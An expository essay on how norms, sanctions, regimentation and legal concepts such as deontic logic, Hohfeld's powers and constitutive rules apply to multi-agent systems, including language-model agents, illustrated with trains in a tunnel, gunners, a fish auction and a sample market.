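# Norms, enforcement and compliance among artificial agents: what AI takes from legal theory and economics

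## Why systems of artificial agents are governed by rules

In a multi-agent system (MAS), several agents that make their own choices act on a shared environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, trading programs, or large language model assistants that book and buy things for their users. An organisation that writes all the agents can set their behaviour in the code. When the agents belong to different owners, nobody has that control, and designers usually turn to norms, which are standards for what agents must, may or must not do that an agent is able to violate. Most of the concepts for working with norms, such as power, violation, sanction and compliance, come from legal philosophy, and economists have rival accounts of the same arrangements.

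### Agents, principals and open systems

In this literature, an agent is a program or machine that selects its own actions. It usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it buys, sells or drives. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, treat the agents in an online market as representatives, even if software does all the haggling. The market's regulations apply to the people behind the agents, who bear the consequences when an agent obeys or disobeys. They compare this to a business owner who hires an accountant to prepare a government filing. The owner is responsible for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. That exception is hard to apply to software, because a program has no professional licence that could be taken away.

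A system is open when agents built by people other than its operator can enter and leave it freely. Bench-Capon points out in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that the operator then cannot control what the agents are able to do, let alone what they are trying to achieve. Noriega and colleagues add that some of the agents may be malicious or incompetent, and that their principals may have conflicting goals. They argue that regulation is worthwhile under these conditions, provided that the activity repeats, the same rules apply to everyone and participants can perceive what the others do.

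In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) argue that putting one programmer in charge would not avoid the problem. Their example is Gofer, a Stanford project that planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots. Members of the department would each program their own, much as they used their own workstations, so no single person would control them all. The population would also change, and nobody would want to reprogram every robot whenever one arrived or left. Even a programmer with full control would have to work out how 100 programs interact.

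The opposite extreme is to let everyone program freely and have the robots resolve conflicts as they arise, either by appealing to a central traffic controller or by negotiating. With no constraints agreed in advance, the controller may get more requests than it can handle, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle course, which they called a social law. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. Each programmer gives up some plans, such as driving on the left, and in return can count on how the other robots will behave.

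### Law, software and organisations as normative systems

The philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot argued in 1993 that, at the right level of abstraction, law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation are all normative systems. In a passage quoted in Logrippo's *Normative Systems* (2007), they define these as "interacting agents whose behaviour can usefully be regarded as governed by norms". The agents may be people, groups of people, computer systems, or a mixture.

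All three involve a gap between the ideal and the actual. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, used the library regulations of Imperial College in London to show where the gap matters. They argue that an analyst needs deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in some form whenever the distinction between what ought to be the case and what is the case has to be explicit. For example, borrowers ought to return books on time. If a programmer built the library's software on the assumption that they always do, the catalogue would list overdue books as on the shelves and have no way to mark them as late. People also depart from statutes and company expenses policies, so a complete description of either has to include both the rules and the departures from them.

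Logrippo accepts the general view but has two reservations. The first is that legal philosophers have long disputed whether the term "normative system" refers to a set of agents or a set of norms. Here it refers to the agents, whose interactions are described partly by what ought to happen. The second, more serious reservation is that in much of computing, forbidding something simply means that it will not happen. A firewall rule that drops all traffic from a certain address cannot be disobeyed, and Logrippo concludes that such a rule works without any notion of obligation. This limits Jones and Sergot's claim but does not refute it. In Logrippo's own example, a hospital's policy is that the accounting department must not see patients' health histories. The hospital can have its software block the request, in which case the ideal and the actual coincide, or it can let the request through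 and penalise the employee, in which case they can differ. Legal concepts are most useful in the second arrangement, which is the only one available for some conduct in any open system. For example, marketplace software cannot make a seller post the goods.

### From traffic laws to language models

Early work on artificial agents did not address this gap. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined robots moving on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, and designed traffic laws that prevent collisions as long as every programmer obeys. Their first law sends every robot along the same snaking route through all points of the grid. It works even for robots that cannot sense one another, but a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach an adjacent point. The second law, for robots that can detect others one step away, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original grid and gives priority at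 junctions to whichever robot arrived first. Each robot's own program chooses its route and can plan one close to the best possible. A good law prevents collisions without dictating every move, as the first law does and as a single programmer controlling all the robots would. In the general model, finding such a law automatically is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

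Three years later, Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, revisited the assumption of obedience. If each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. Tennenholtz therefore looked for laws that are stable for cautious agents, which judge an action by its worst possible result. A law is stable if, as long as the other agent obeys, no forbidden action guarantees a better result than the permitted ones do. A convention is a law that permits each agent exactly one action, and some encounters have a stable law but no stable convention. Other encounters have no stable law, however carefully it is drafted, so the designer has to add something to the law to make obedience rational.

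Some researchers built the rules into the software environments where agents meet. These environments, called electronic institutions, give each participant a role and a set of available moves. In Bench-Capon's description, an institution might offer a menu of actions with the forbidden ones greyed out. Other researchers left agents able to break the rules and studied how they reason about violations. By 2005 the subject had its own symposium in Britain, with proceedings introduced by Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen (AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2005). Much of the later work came out of seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The report of the March 2015 meeting (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, 2015, in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*) describes the field as combining models of obligations, permissions and prohibitions with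 models of interacting agents, and drawing on disciplines including sociology, philosophy, economics and legal science. The participants planned a handbook and suggested audit, cybersecurity and governance, among others, as candidates for a "killer application".

A classic software agent runs on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer has written out, whereas newer agents built on language models get most of their behaviour from training on vast amounts of text, and then from prompts, memory and tools. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that the rush to build these newer agents may waste effort on problems that the older field of agent research has already solved. They also report a complaint from within that field that many products sold as multi-agent systems have little real autonomy or social interaction. The complaint is fair where one company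 runs every agent and scripts the order in which they speak. Norms in the full sense may add little to such a system, because it is in effect controlled by a single programmer.

In another respect, though, the newer agents strengthen the old argument, because even an owner who controls an agent's code no longer controls its conduct. In 1995, the operator of an open system could not inspect other people's agents, but it could read its own. Bădică and colleagues call the knowledge inside a language model a black box. A developer could tell from a written list of goals and plans what an agent would do in an unfamiliar situation, but cannot tell this from a language model, even with all the model's weights.

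### Two trains and a tunnel

A small example helps to compare the ways of governing agents. *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) used it to study social laws, and Bench-Capon took it up to connect that work with human law. An eastbound and a westbound train run around a circular railway. Each has its own track except in a tunnel that both must pass through, which has room for only one train. At any moment a train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or inside it, and it can move or idle. Moving takes it from away to waiting, from waiting to inside, and from inside to away again.

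Each train has three possible positions, so there are nine joint states. Each train also has two choices, so there are four joint actions in every state. Only the state with both trains inside is a disaster. The trains cannot leave that state, because neither can move after a crash.

The operator wants to keep the system out of that state, and a two-part norm is enough. No train may idle in the tunnel, and the eastbound train may not enter unless the westbound train is away.

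| | Westbound away | Westbound waiting | Westbound inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eastbound away** | no restriction | no restriction | westbound must leave |
| **Eastbound waiting** | eastbound may enter | eastbound must hold | eastbound must hold, westbound must leave |
| **Eastbound inside** | eastbound must leave | eastbound must leave | crash |

Both parts are necessary. If the eastbound train enters legally while the westbound train is away, the westbound train may have reached the entrance by the next step, and its priority allows it to go straight in. This is safe only because the eastbound train must be leaving at the same moment. The ban on entering while the westbound train is inside is stricter than necessary if everyone obeys, because the westbound train would leave just as the eastbound train entered, but it is needed in case the westbound train disobeys or breaks down.

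The norm forbids actions, although the operator's objective concerns a state. Bench-Capon's explanation is that an agent chooses its own action but not the joint action it takes part in. A driver who can see only the train's own position cannot tell whether moving off from the entrance will end in a crash, because that depends on the other train. So the norm has to prohibit every entry that could go wrong, including many that would have been safe. It also has to depend on something the driver can check, which is why the eastbound driver needs a view of the other train or a signal.

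The norm also treats the trains unequally. Only the eastbound train ever has to wait at the entrance, so its driver has more reason to cheat. The operator could physically prevent the forbidden entry, fine the eastbound train for it, or rely on a driver who regards the rule as binding.

### Three ways to keep a gunner at the post

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a well-known model of those three options in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), in which two soldiers must hold off an enemy. Bench-Capon retells the story with machine gunners. If both stay at their guns, they delay the enemy long enough for reinforcements to arrive, and both may survive. If one runs, he escapes unharmed, while the other still delays the enemy but dies. If both run, the enemy wins and takes them prisoner. Each gunner does better by running whatever the other does, because escape is better than a risk of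 death if the other stays, and capture is better than certain death if the other runs. So both run. This is worse for them than if both had stayed, and it is the only outcome in which the enemy wins.

An army can keep its gunners from deserting in three ways. It can chain them to their guns, so that they cannot desert even if they want to. This is regimentation, which means designing a system so that agents cannot perform the forbidden action. The army can also shoot deserters, which leaves gunners able to run but makes running worse for them than staying. The shooting is a sanction, a consequence attached to a violation because it is a violation. Finally, the army can use regimental history, loyalty to comrades and mottoes such as "death before dishonour" to train soldiers who would not want to run. This produces acceptance, in which soldiers treat the duty to stay as itself a reason for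 staying.

Actual cases are not always so distinct. Ullmann-Margalit's soldiers were mortarmen, and the first remedy was to lay mines, which make flight very dangerous but still possible. A mine is like a chain because nobody has to detect or judge deserters, but it is also like a threat because a soldier can still risk fleeing.

Threats may depend on loyalty. Bench-Capon imagines a single sniper posted behind two gunners, able to hit only one of them if they run. A gunner who runs alone is certain to die, and so is the comrade left at the gun. If both run, each has an even chance of surviving. Each gunner now does best to stay if the other stays and to run if the other runs. The sniper makes it possible for both to stay but does not guarantee it, because each gunner's decision depends on a guess about the other's character.

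Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, objected that remedies of this kind remove the soldiers' dilemma rather than solve it. Two wholly self-interested people in that position have no way out. Coercion and a sense of honour come from outside the dilemma and help by changing the motives that created it. Nothing in the situation explains why honour should develop there rather than mines or punishment. This objection is serious for a theory of where norms come from, but much less so for a theory of design, because the designer of a multi-agent system stands outside the situation and is free to change it.

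Chains and snipers act on a soldier's surroundings, and the operator of an open system controls the agents' surroundings in the same way. Accepting a norm, however, happens within the agent. The operator can state a norm in plain words to a language-model agent, but whether the agent treats it as a reason depends on its training and its principal's instructions, and the operator sets neither.

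## What a norm is: duties, powers and rules that define

An operator who wants to state a norm, in code or in plain words to a language-model agent, first has to decide what to include. "Buyers should pay promptly" leaves out most of the information needed to tell whether a buyer has broken it. A fuller version might be "If a seller confirms an order, the buyer must pay within 48 hours or lose its deposit."

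### The parts of a regulative norm

This is a regulative norm, one that obliges, forbids or permits an action. It has an addressee (the buyer), a condition (the seller's confirmation), a required action (paying), a deadline (48 hours) and a sanction (losing the deposit). Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's "grammar of institutions", from political science, divides rules into similar parts.

Leaving part of a norm vague invites disputes. A designer can require an action, such as sending the money, or a state, such as the money being in the seller's account, and the choice determines who bears the loss if a bank mislays the transfer. Without a deadline, a buyer who has not paid can always say that payment is coming, and nobody can show a violation. Prohibitions mostly avoid this problem because doing the forbidden thing is itself a violation. Many norms have no sanction.

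*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* reduces these parts to a ground, which describes an agent's circumstances, and a consequence, which states what the agent must, may or must not do in them. The paper's example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid, each with a protected area of nine squares around it. One norm is that if two robots' areas do not overlap, a robot may not move so that they overlap by two or three squares. In this format, a deadline becomes part of the consequence, and a sanction becomes a separate norm whose ground is that an agent has violated the original one.

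Norms are easy to confuse with goals, which also shape behaviour. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) cite the sociologist Göran Therborn's distinction between doing something because it is right and doing it because it leads to an end. A programmer can give a buying agent the goal of paying on time, but the agent may sacrifice that goal to a more valuable one. Without a norm outside the agent, the seller has no grounds for complaint.

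An agent can disobey a norm but not a physical constraint, such as a firewall. Noriega and colleagues compare any constraint of this kind to the conservation of energy, which makes it debatable whether unbreakable software rules count as norms.

Regularities are the hardest to separate from norms, partly because English uses "norm" for both. Boella and colleagues set aside the sense of "norm" as an average or typical pattern. If most buyers in a market pay within an hour, one that takes a day is unusual but has violated nothing. The sociologist Jack Gibbs, whom they cite, distinguished a group's expectation of what people will do from its evaluation of what they ought to do. A slow buyer departs only from the expectation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attributed the difference to what he called the internal point of view, the attitude of people who use a rule as a standard for criticising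 themselves and others.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright largely founded modern deontic logic in 1951, on an analogy with the logic of necessity and possibility. Something is possible if its opposite is not necessary, and in the same way something is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the other notions then have these definitions:

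- *p* is permissible, P*p*, if ¬O¬*p*: there is no obligation that *p* be false.
- *p* is forbidden, F*p*, if O¬*p*: there is an obligation that *p* be false.
- *p* is optional if neither O*p* nor O¬*p* holds.

The analogy fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but an obligatory payment may never be made. The system that became standard therefore drops the principle that O*p* implies *p* and keeps a weaker one, called D, that O*p* implies P*p*. Under another axiom, K, O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* together imply O*q*. The system also makes every logical consequence of an obligatory thing obligatory, as McNamara and Prakken explain in *Introduction*, their survey of the field.

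One can picture all this with possible worlds. Some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything in them goes as the norms require, and O*p* means that *p* is true in all of them. At least one ideal world must exist, so duties can never conflict. This makes it hard to model an agent that serves a principal and trades under a market's rules, because the principal's instructions may conflict with those rules. McNamara and Prakken describe a remedy from Carlos Alchourrón, who separated norms from statements that norms exist, so that an observer can report without contradiction that a rulebook contains contradictory rules.

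The operator O also leaves out who has to act. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger combined "shall" with an operator meaning that an agent sees to it that something is the case. Lars Lindahl then used this language to list the normative positions that one agent can have towards one state of affairs. For example, the rules may or may not permit a buyer to bring it about that the seller has the money, to prevent this, or to stay passive. This gives eight combinations, but the logic excludes the one that forbids all three, leaving seven. A duty to pay is the position in which the buyer may bring it about that the seller has the money, but may neither prevent this nor stay passive. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot argue that this theory is relevant both to representing legal knowledge and to specifying computer systems.

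### What to do after doing wrong

Suppose that a delivery company tells its robots not to do harm, and to compensate anyone they do harm. To prevent fraud, it also tells them not to pay compensation when they have done no harm. A robot then breaks a customer's gate. With *h* for harm and *c* for compensation, the most literal translation into standard deontic logic is:

1. O¬*h*: the robot ought not to do harm.
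2. O(¬*h* → ¬*c*): it ought to be that if the robot does no harm, it pays no compensation.
3. *h* → O*c*: if the robot does harm, it ought to pay compensation.
4. *h*: the robot does harm.

These lines are consistent in English but contradictory in the logic. Lines 1 and 2 give O¬*c* by axiom K, and lines 3 and 4 give O*c*. By axiom D, both cannot hold. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, software that reasoned this way could derive any duty, such as a duty to break every gate in the street.

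The puzzle has the same form as one the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but does not. Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies because someone has violated another duty. Such duties are common, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples such as apologising to a friend one has hurt and paying a fine on late library books.

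Lines 2 and 3 put the O in different places. Making them match, an obvious repair, would make one of the company's instructions redundant. If O covers the whole of both conditionals, line 3 becomes O(*h* → *c*). This follows from line 1, because "if there is harm, there is compensation" is trivially true in every world without harm, as is "if there is harm, the robot breaks the fence as well". If O covers only the second half of both conditionals, line 2 becomes ¬*h* → O¬*c*, which follows trivially from line 4.

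Dropping the instruction about fraud removes the contradiction but leaves what Prakken and Sergot called the "pragmatic oddity", in which the robot ought both to do no harm and to compensate for it. The problem is worse if *c* means "compensates for harm done". Compensating for harm implies having done harm, so O*c* implies O*h*, and the robot has a duty to do harm. This is a milder version of James Forrester's puzzle about a gentle murderer. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. Killing gently is killing, so once Smith kills her, it follows in the logic that he ought to kill her.

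In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot trace the problem to the way standard deontic logic sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal, without ranking one non-ideal world above another. In the earlier approach of Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, which does rank them, O(*c* | *h*) means that the robot pays compensation in the best of the worlds where it has done harm. A world without harm is better still, so O¬*h* remains true and there is no contradiction.

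Under this ranking, a robot that knows compensation is best if harm occurs, and that harm has occurred, still cannot derive an unconditional duty to compensate, because the best worlds overall contain neither harm nor compensation. Some logicians add that inference, known as factual detachment, but then they have to give up or restrict the inference from what ideally ought to happen to what ought to happen if it does. One way is to bring in time, so that the robot reasons from the ideal until it breaks the gate and from the facts afterwards. This works for compensation, which comes after the harm, but not for gentle murder, where Smith violates one duty and fulfils the other in a single act.

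Prakken and Sergot show why a contrary-to-duty rule should not be treated as an exception, even though that would be simpler. The regulations for some holiday cottages might say that there must be no fence, that any fence must be white, and that cottages by the sea may have a fence. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has violated nothing, because the ban does not apply there. An inland owner with a white fence has complied with the colour rule but still owes any fine for having a fence. A programmer who coded both the colour rule and the seaside rule as exceptions would wrongly excuse the inland owner. Similarly, a company that pays for broken gates does not gain permission to break them.

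So a system for enforcing norms has to represent violations explicitly. The American logician Alan Ross Anderson did so by adding a constant, V, and defining O*p* as □(¬*p* → V), meaning that necessarily, if *p* is false, V is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anderson first read V as something like "there is a liability to sanction", although it can also mean simply that someone has violated a norm. The simpler reading suits multi-agent systems better, because an agent may violate a norm without anyone noticing or punishing it. But a single constant is not enough, because once the robot has broken the gate, V is true whether it pays or not, and so gives it no reason to pay. With separate marks for doing harm and for failing to compensate, a robot that pays has one violation instead of two. A working system therefore needs to record which agent violated which norm,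 and when.

### Rules that define

Deontic logic covers only part of what a rulebook contains. McNamara and Prakken were surprised at how few researchers in AI and law had used it to represent legal knowledge. One explanation they offered was that many legal concepts are not about obligation. "Vehicle" and "nationality", for example, are purely definitional.

Rules that supply such definitions are constitutive norms. The philosopher John Searle gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, compares a knife with a twenty-dollar bill. The knife works because of its physical structure, but the bill works only because people collectively accept it as money. Being money, property or a promise is a status, and in Searle's account these statuses always carry rights, duties or other such powers. The rule that makes a piece of paper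 count as money creates something new, while a rule to drive on the right regulates driving that would happen anyway.

A status can exist in a market of software agents without the agents collectively accepting anything. Noriega and colleagues hold that what an agent does in the market's computer system counts as an act in the outside world, because the agents represent people.

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argue that constitutive rules reduce to regulative ones. In their simplified version of property, "the first to occupy land owns it" becomes two instructions, to use the land if you occupied it first and not to use it if the other party did. Searle replies that ownership is a right, which does not require the owner to use the land, and that no list of instructions to use or not use something implies a right. Hindriks and Guala could meet part of this objection by ordering only the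 latecomer to keep off and leaving the owner free. But their instructions would still not explain how the owner can sell the land and so change who has to keep off.

Even if the reduction works, constitutive rules can be worth keeping because they can reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose buyers can accept an offer in three ways, and acceptance has four consequences, such as duties to pay and to ship. Linking each way of accepting directly to each consequence takes twelve rules. With "acceptance" as an intermediate status, seven are enough, since three define it and four state its consequences. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross made this point about ownership in his 1950s essay *Tû-Tû*. Ross concluded that such words refer to nothing and only simplify how the rules are presented, so the argument supports using constitutive rules in software without supporting Searle's belief in a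 new level of reality.

### Powers

An owner who sells land exercises a power, which is the capacity to change people's duties or rights by a recognised act. Most later work builds on the analysis in Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *An Analytical Theory of Rights* (2024), Hohfeld complained that lawyers assumed all legal relations to be rights and duties, even in complicated cases such as options. The holder of an option to buy a house has a power to create two duties, the holder's duty to buy the house and the owner's duty to hand it over. Neither duty exists until the holder exercises the option.

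Hohfeld's scheme, which appears in *Hohfeld on Rights*, has four pairs of correlatives. If one party has the first member of a pair, the other party has the second.

| One party has | The other party has | Example from a market |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Duty | The seller has a right to the price, and the buyer a duty to pay it |
| Privilege | No-right | The buyer may ignore an offer, and the seller has no right to an answer |
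| Power | Liability | The buyer can accept an open offer, and so bind the seller |
| Immunity | Disability | After the sale, the seller cannot raise the price |

"Liability" here means being open to a change, possibly a welcome one, in one's legal position. The relations in the top two rows concern what people do, and the ones in the bottom two concern changes to those relations. In Hohfeld's example, A posts a letter offering to sell B some land for ten thousand dollars. B then has a power, because B can bind them both by posting a letter of acceptance.

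Researchers in normative multi-agent systems treat Hohfeld's analysis as fundamental, but according to *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, logicians had not fully settled how to formalise it a century later. Kanger and Lindahl's positions describe who must or may do what at a given moment, whereas an account of power must describe how one set of positions replaces another.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart made powers central to the difference between a legal system and a mere set of duties. Primary rules require or forbid actions. A community that had only primary rules could not deliberately change them, conclusively decide whether someone had broken them, or resolve doubts about which rules it had. Secondary rules address these problems. Rules of change let people make and repeal rules, and let private individuals make contracts and wills. Rules of adjudication give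 judges the power to decide disputes. The rule of recognition sets out what makes a rule valid, such as enactment by a parliament, and it exists because officials use it in practice.

A multi-agent system needs these rules too. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) treats secondary rules as counts-as rules that modify other rules. For example, a government's vote for a change counts as enacting it. King distinguishes how a legislator *should* change the rules, which is a matter of duty, from when it *can*, which is a matter of power. Working out whether a change is valid is difficult because changing a counts-as rule also changes the circumstances on which later changes depend.

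The rule of recognition matters more with language-model agents. An older agent loaded its norms from a file, so a seller could not add one by mentioning it in a message. A language-model agent receives norms, offers and advertisements as text. If a seller writes "under the new market rules, buyers must pay in advance", the buyer's agent needs a way to tell whether that is really a rule. An operator could make its signature the test of a rule's validity, but only if the agents apply that test.

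Powers also differ from duties in what happens when someone fails to follow the rule. Hart pointed out that a will without enough witnesses is void, but the person who made it has committed no offence. A designer who represented every rule as a duty would have to treat a failed attempt to exercise a power as a violation.

Jones and Sergot made this precise in a 1996 paper on institutionalised power. They wrote the counts-as relation as a special conditional, *A* ⇒ₛ *B*, meaning that *A* counts as *B* in institution *s*. If *A* occurs, *B* becomes official in *s*, but not necessarily anywhere else. An agent has a power if its performing a certain procedure, under the right conditions, counts in the institution as producing a certain result.

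Having a power is different from having the practical ability or the permission to act. Anyone can say the words of a marriage ceremony, but they marry a couple only if the speaker has the power to do so. The logician David Makinson described a priest whose church forbids marrying a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to bring up their children in the faith. If the priest marries them without the promise, the marriage is still valid, though the priest may be reprimanded. The same can happen with software agents. A principal may tell an agent not to spend more than €300, while the market lets the agent accept offers of any size. If the agent accepts an offer for €400, it disobeys the principal, but the principal is still bound by the deal.

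### A sale from offer to late payment

A small market puts these pieces together. It has four rules, leaving out those on shipping:

1. An "accept" message from a registered buyer, quoting an offer that is still open, counts as acceptance of that offer.
2. A buyer that has accepted an offer must pay the price within 48 hours.
3. A buyer that violates rule 2 must pay the price plus 5% within a further 48 hours.
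4. If a buyer violates rule 3, the operator can suspend its account.

Rule 1 is constitutive and gives buyers a power. Rules 2 and 3 impose duties, and rule 3 is contrary-to-duty, meaning that it applies when another duty has been violated. Rule 4 gives the operator a power that arises only if there is a violation. The duties fall on the buyer's principal, though its agent may make the payment.

| Time | Event | Result in the market |
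|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Seller offers 200 air filters for €400, open until 17:00 | Buyer has the power to accept |
| Monday 11:00 | Buyer's agent sends "accept" | The message counts as acceptance; buyer must pay €400 by Wednesday 11:00 |
| Wednesday 11:00 | No payment has arrived | Buyer has violated rule 2 and must pay €420 by Friday 11:00 |
| Thursday 15:00 | Buyer pays €420 | Buyer has fulfilled rule 3; the violation of rule 2 stays on its record |

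The only physical event on Monday at 11:00 is the arrival of some data at a server. Rule 1 makes this arrival an acceptance, and rule 2 attaches a duty to acceptances. If the same data had arrived at 17:05, it would have had no effect, and the buyer would not have violated any duty.

The deadlines keep the contrary-to-duty problem under control. When Wednesday's deadline passes, the duty to pay €400 ends, and the market records a violation and creates a duty to pay €420. The buyer never has to pay one amount and also refrain from paying the other. If a programmer left the original debt in place, the buyer would owe €820.

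The record matters even after the buyer has paid. Suppose the market also has an exception that extends the deadline to Friday if its payment service breaks down. A buyer that pays €400 on Thursday after a breakdown has complied fully, like the owner of the seaside cottage. The buyer in the table has paid everything it owes, but late, and a seller choosing between the two may reasonably prefer the one that complied fully.

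### Vehicles in the park

Rule 1 is easy to apply because software can recognise an "accept" message. Suppose instead that the agents negotiate in English, and the buyer's agent replies, "Sounds good, as long as they get here by Friday." Traditional common law treats a reply that adds a condition as a counter-offer, but Friday delivery could be read here as either a condition or a hope.

Hart's example of this problem is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area in which someone has to decide whether they apply. He called this feature open texture. Lon Fuller doubted that even the core could be settled without asking about the rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount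 a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to stop them.

Exceptions are a separate difficulty. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the ban applies to one in an emergency. Standard deontic logic handles this case badly, because driving an ambulance into the park implies driving a vehicle into it, so a ban on vehicles entails a ban on ambulances. Logics with conditional obligations do better. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that it contains poison. Such logics can handle any exception that someone has written down, but they cannot supply exceptions that nobody thought of.

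A formal norm therefore loses some of the law's capacity to adapt to new cases. Sileno (2022), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, notes that legislators sometimes deliberately leave a text ambiguous for political reasons, and that laws have to cover situations that have not yet arisen. In return, a formal norm offers predictability. King argues that people can predict judgments if legislators and judges apply the same formal reasoning to the same rules. Sileno doubts that this amounts to certainty, because a program may derive its conclusions flawlessly and still be wrong if a programmer left out a relevant fact or mistranslated the law. Formalizing the law still requires interpretation, but a programmer does it in advance, and the people affected may never see it.

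Agents that read ordinary language change this trade-off. An operator can tell them that goods must arrive in "reasonable packaging" without defining it, and they can apply the phrase to goods that the operator never considered. But this leaves the interpretation to the parties, and the seller's agent has an incentive to call a thin cardboard box reasonable when the buyer's agent would gain by rejecting it. Even an agent with no such bias applies a reading that it acquired in training, so Sileno's questions about systems trained on data apply to it: whether the training examples represent the cases it now faces, and whether the reasons behind their labels still hold.

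For this reason, it makes sense to keep the norms on acceptance, price and deadlines formal, since both sides need to know their rights and duties immediately. It makes sense to use ordinary language where a fixed definition would give the wrong result too often. The market then needs one of Hart's rules of adjudication, to give someone other than the buyer and seller the power to decide what counts as reasonable packaging. Sileno also wants designers to include a right of appeal and a way for courts to overrule the system, on the assumption that any automated decision may be wrong.

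## Rules that cannot be broken

Regimentation means designing a system so that its agents cannot break a rule. For example, if a market's software rejects every bid from a buyer without enough credit, nobody has to work out afterwards who overbid and what to do about it. Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with introducing the idea to research on agents, and contrast it with regulation, which leaves agents able to violate a constraint and tries to ensure that they choose not to.

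### Deleting moves from the railway

The two trains and their tunnel show what regimentation does. The operator can draw each of the nine joint states as a point and each joint action as an arrow to the state it produces. Nothing leads out of the crash. The other eight states have four arrows each, counting those where both trains idle, which makes 32. Only three of them lead into the crash:

| Eastbound train | Westbound train | Part of the norm that deletes the arrow |
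|---|---|---|
| Waiting, moves | Waiting, moves | Eastbound may not enter |
| Waiting, moves | Inside, idles | Eastbound may not enter; no idling in the tunnel |
| Inside, idles | Waiting, moves | No idling in the tunnel |

Bench-Capon represents the norm by removing every arrow that would break it. This removes 11 of the 32 arrows, including all three in the table, so no sequence of the remaining 21 ends in a crash. For larger systems, a program called a model checker can test whether any sequence ends in a crash.

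Deleting three arrows would have been enough in theory, but each arrow represents a joint action, and locking one train's brakes controls only that train's half of the action.

One part of the norm is also easier to engineer than the other. Locking brakes can hold a train at the entrance, but the ban on idling in the tunnel is an obligation to move. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) points out that obligations are harder to impose than prohibitions. A designer can disable a forbidden action, but an agent with only one action left may still fail to perform it. If the eastbound train breaks down in the tunnel while the westbound train is waiting, the crash shown by the third arrow in the table becomes possible again, because the norm never requires the westbound train to wait. To prevent it,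 the operator would have to lock the westbound train's brakes too whenever the tunnel is occupied.

### A fish market with a governor for every buyer

Electronic institutions apply the same method to conversations. Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* explains them using the fish auction at Blanes in Catalonia, where an auctioneer calls out falling prices for a box of fish until a buyer says "mine". The auction house has already checked that the buyer has enough credit to pay.

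The software version gives every participant a role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer, and divides the market's business into scenes, such as admission, bidding and settlement. Each scene has a script, which is a diagram like the one for the trains, except that the arrows stand for messages. The script also fixes when each role may enter or leave. For example, buyers can enter the auction room only when the auctioneer is ready and there are goods to sell, and they can leave the auction house only after paying what they owe.

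A message has the form λ(*speaker*, *hearer*; φ; *t*), where λ is a type of speech act, such as a request or a promise, φ is its content and *t* is the time. The institution attaches a program called a governor to each agent and passes all the agent's messages through it. The governor stops any message that does not match an arrow leading out of the scene's current state. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues specify that agents can interact only through these messages, so the institution has complete control over what happens inside it.

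Some actions that a governor refuses would not have been violations. At the auction, any gesture other than a bid counts as declining to buy, much as a will without enough witnesses is void. By contrast, a buyer in a physical market could break the rule that buyers must pay before leaving by slipping out, but the software removes that option.

### Where the control stops

The governor cannot stop a fisherman from selling the catch on the quay before it reaches the auction. Noriega leaves that to contracts. Noriega and colleagues illustrate the general distinction with an example from banking. A bank can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, because the balance is an entry in its own records, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. It can refuse to pay the cheque, though a shopkeeper may already have handed over the goods.

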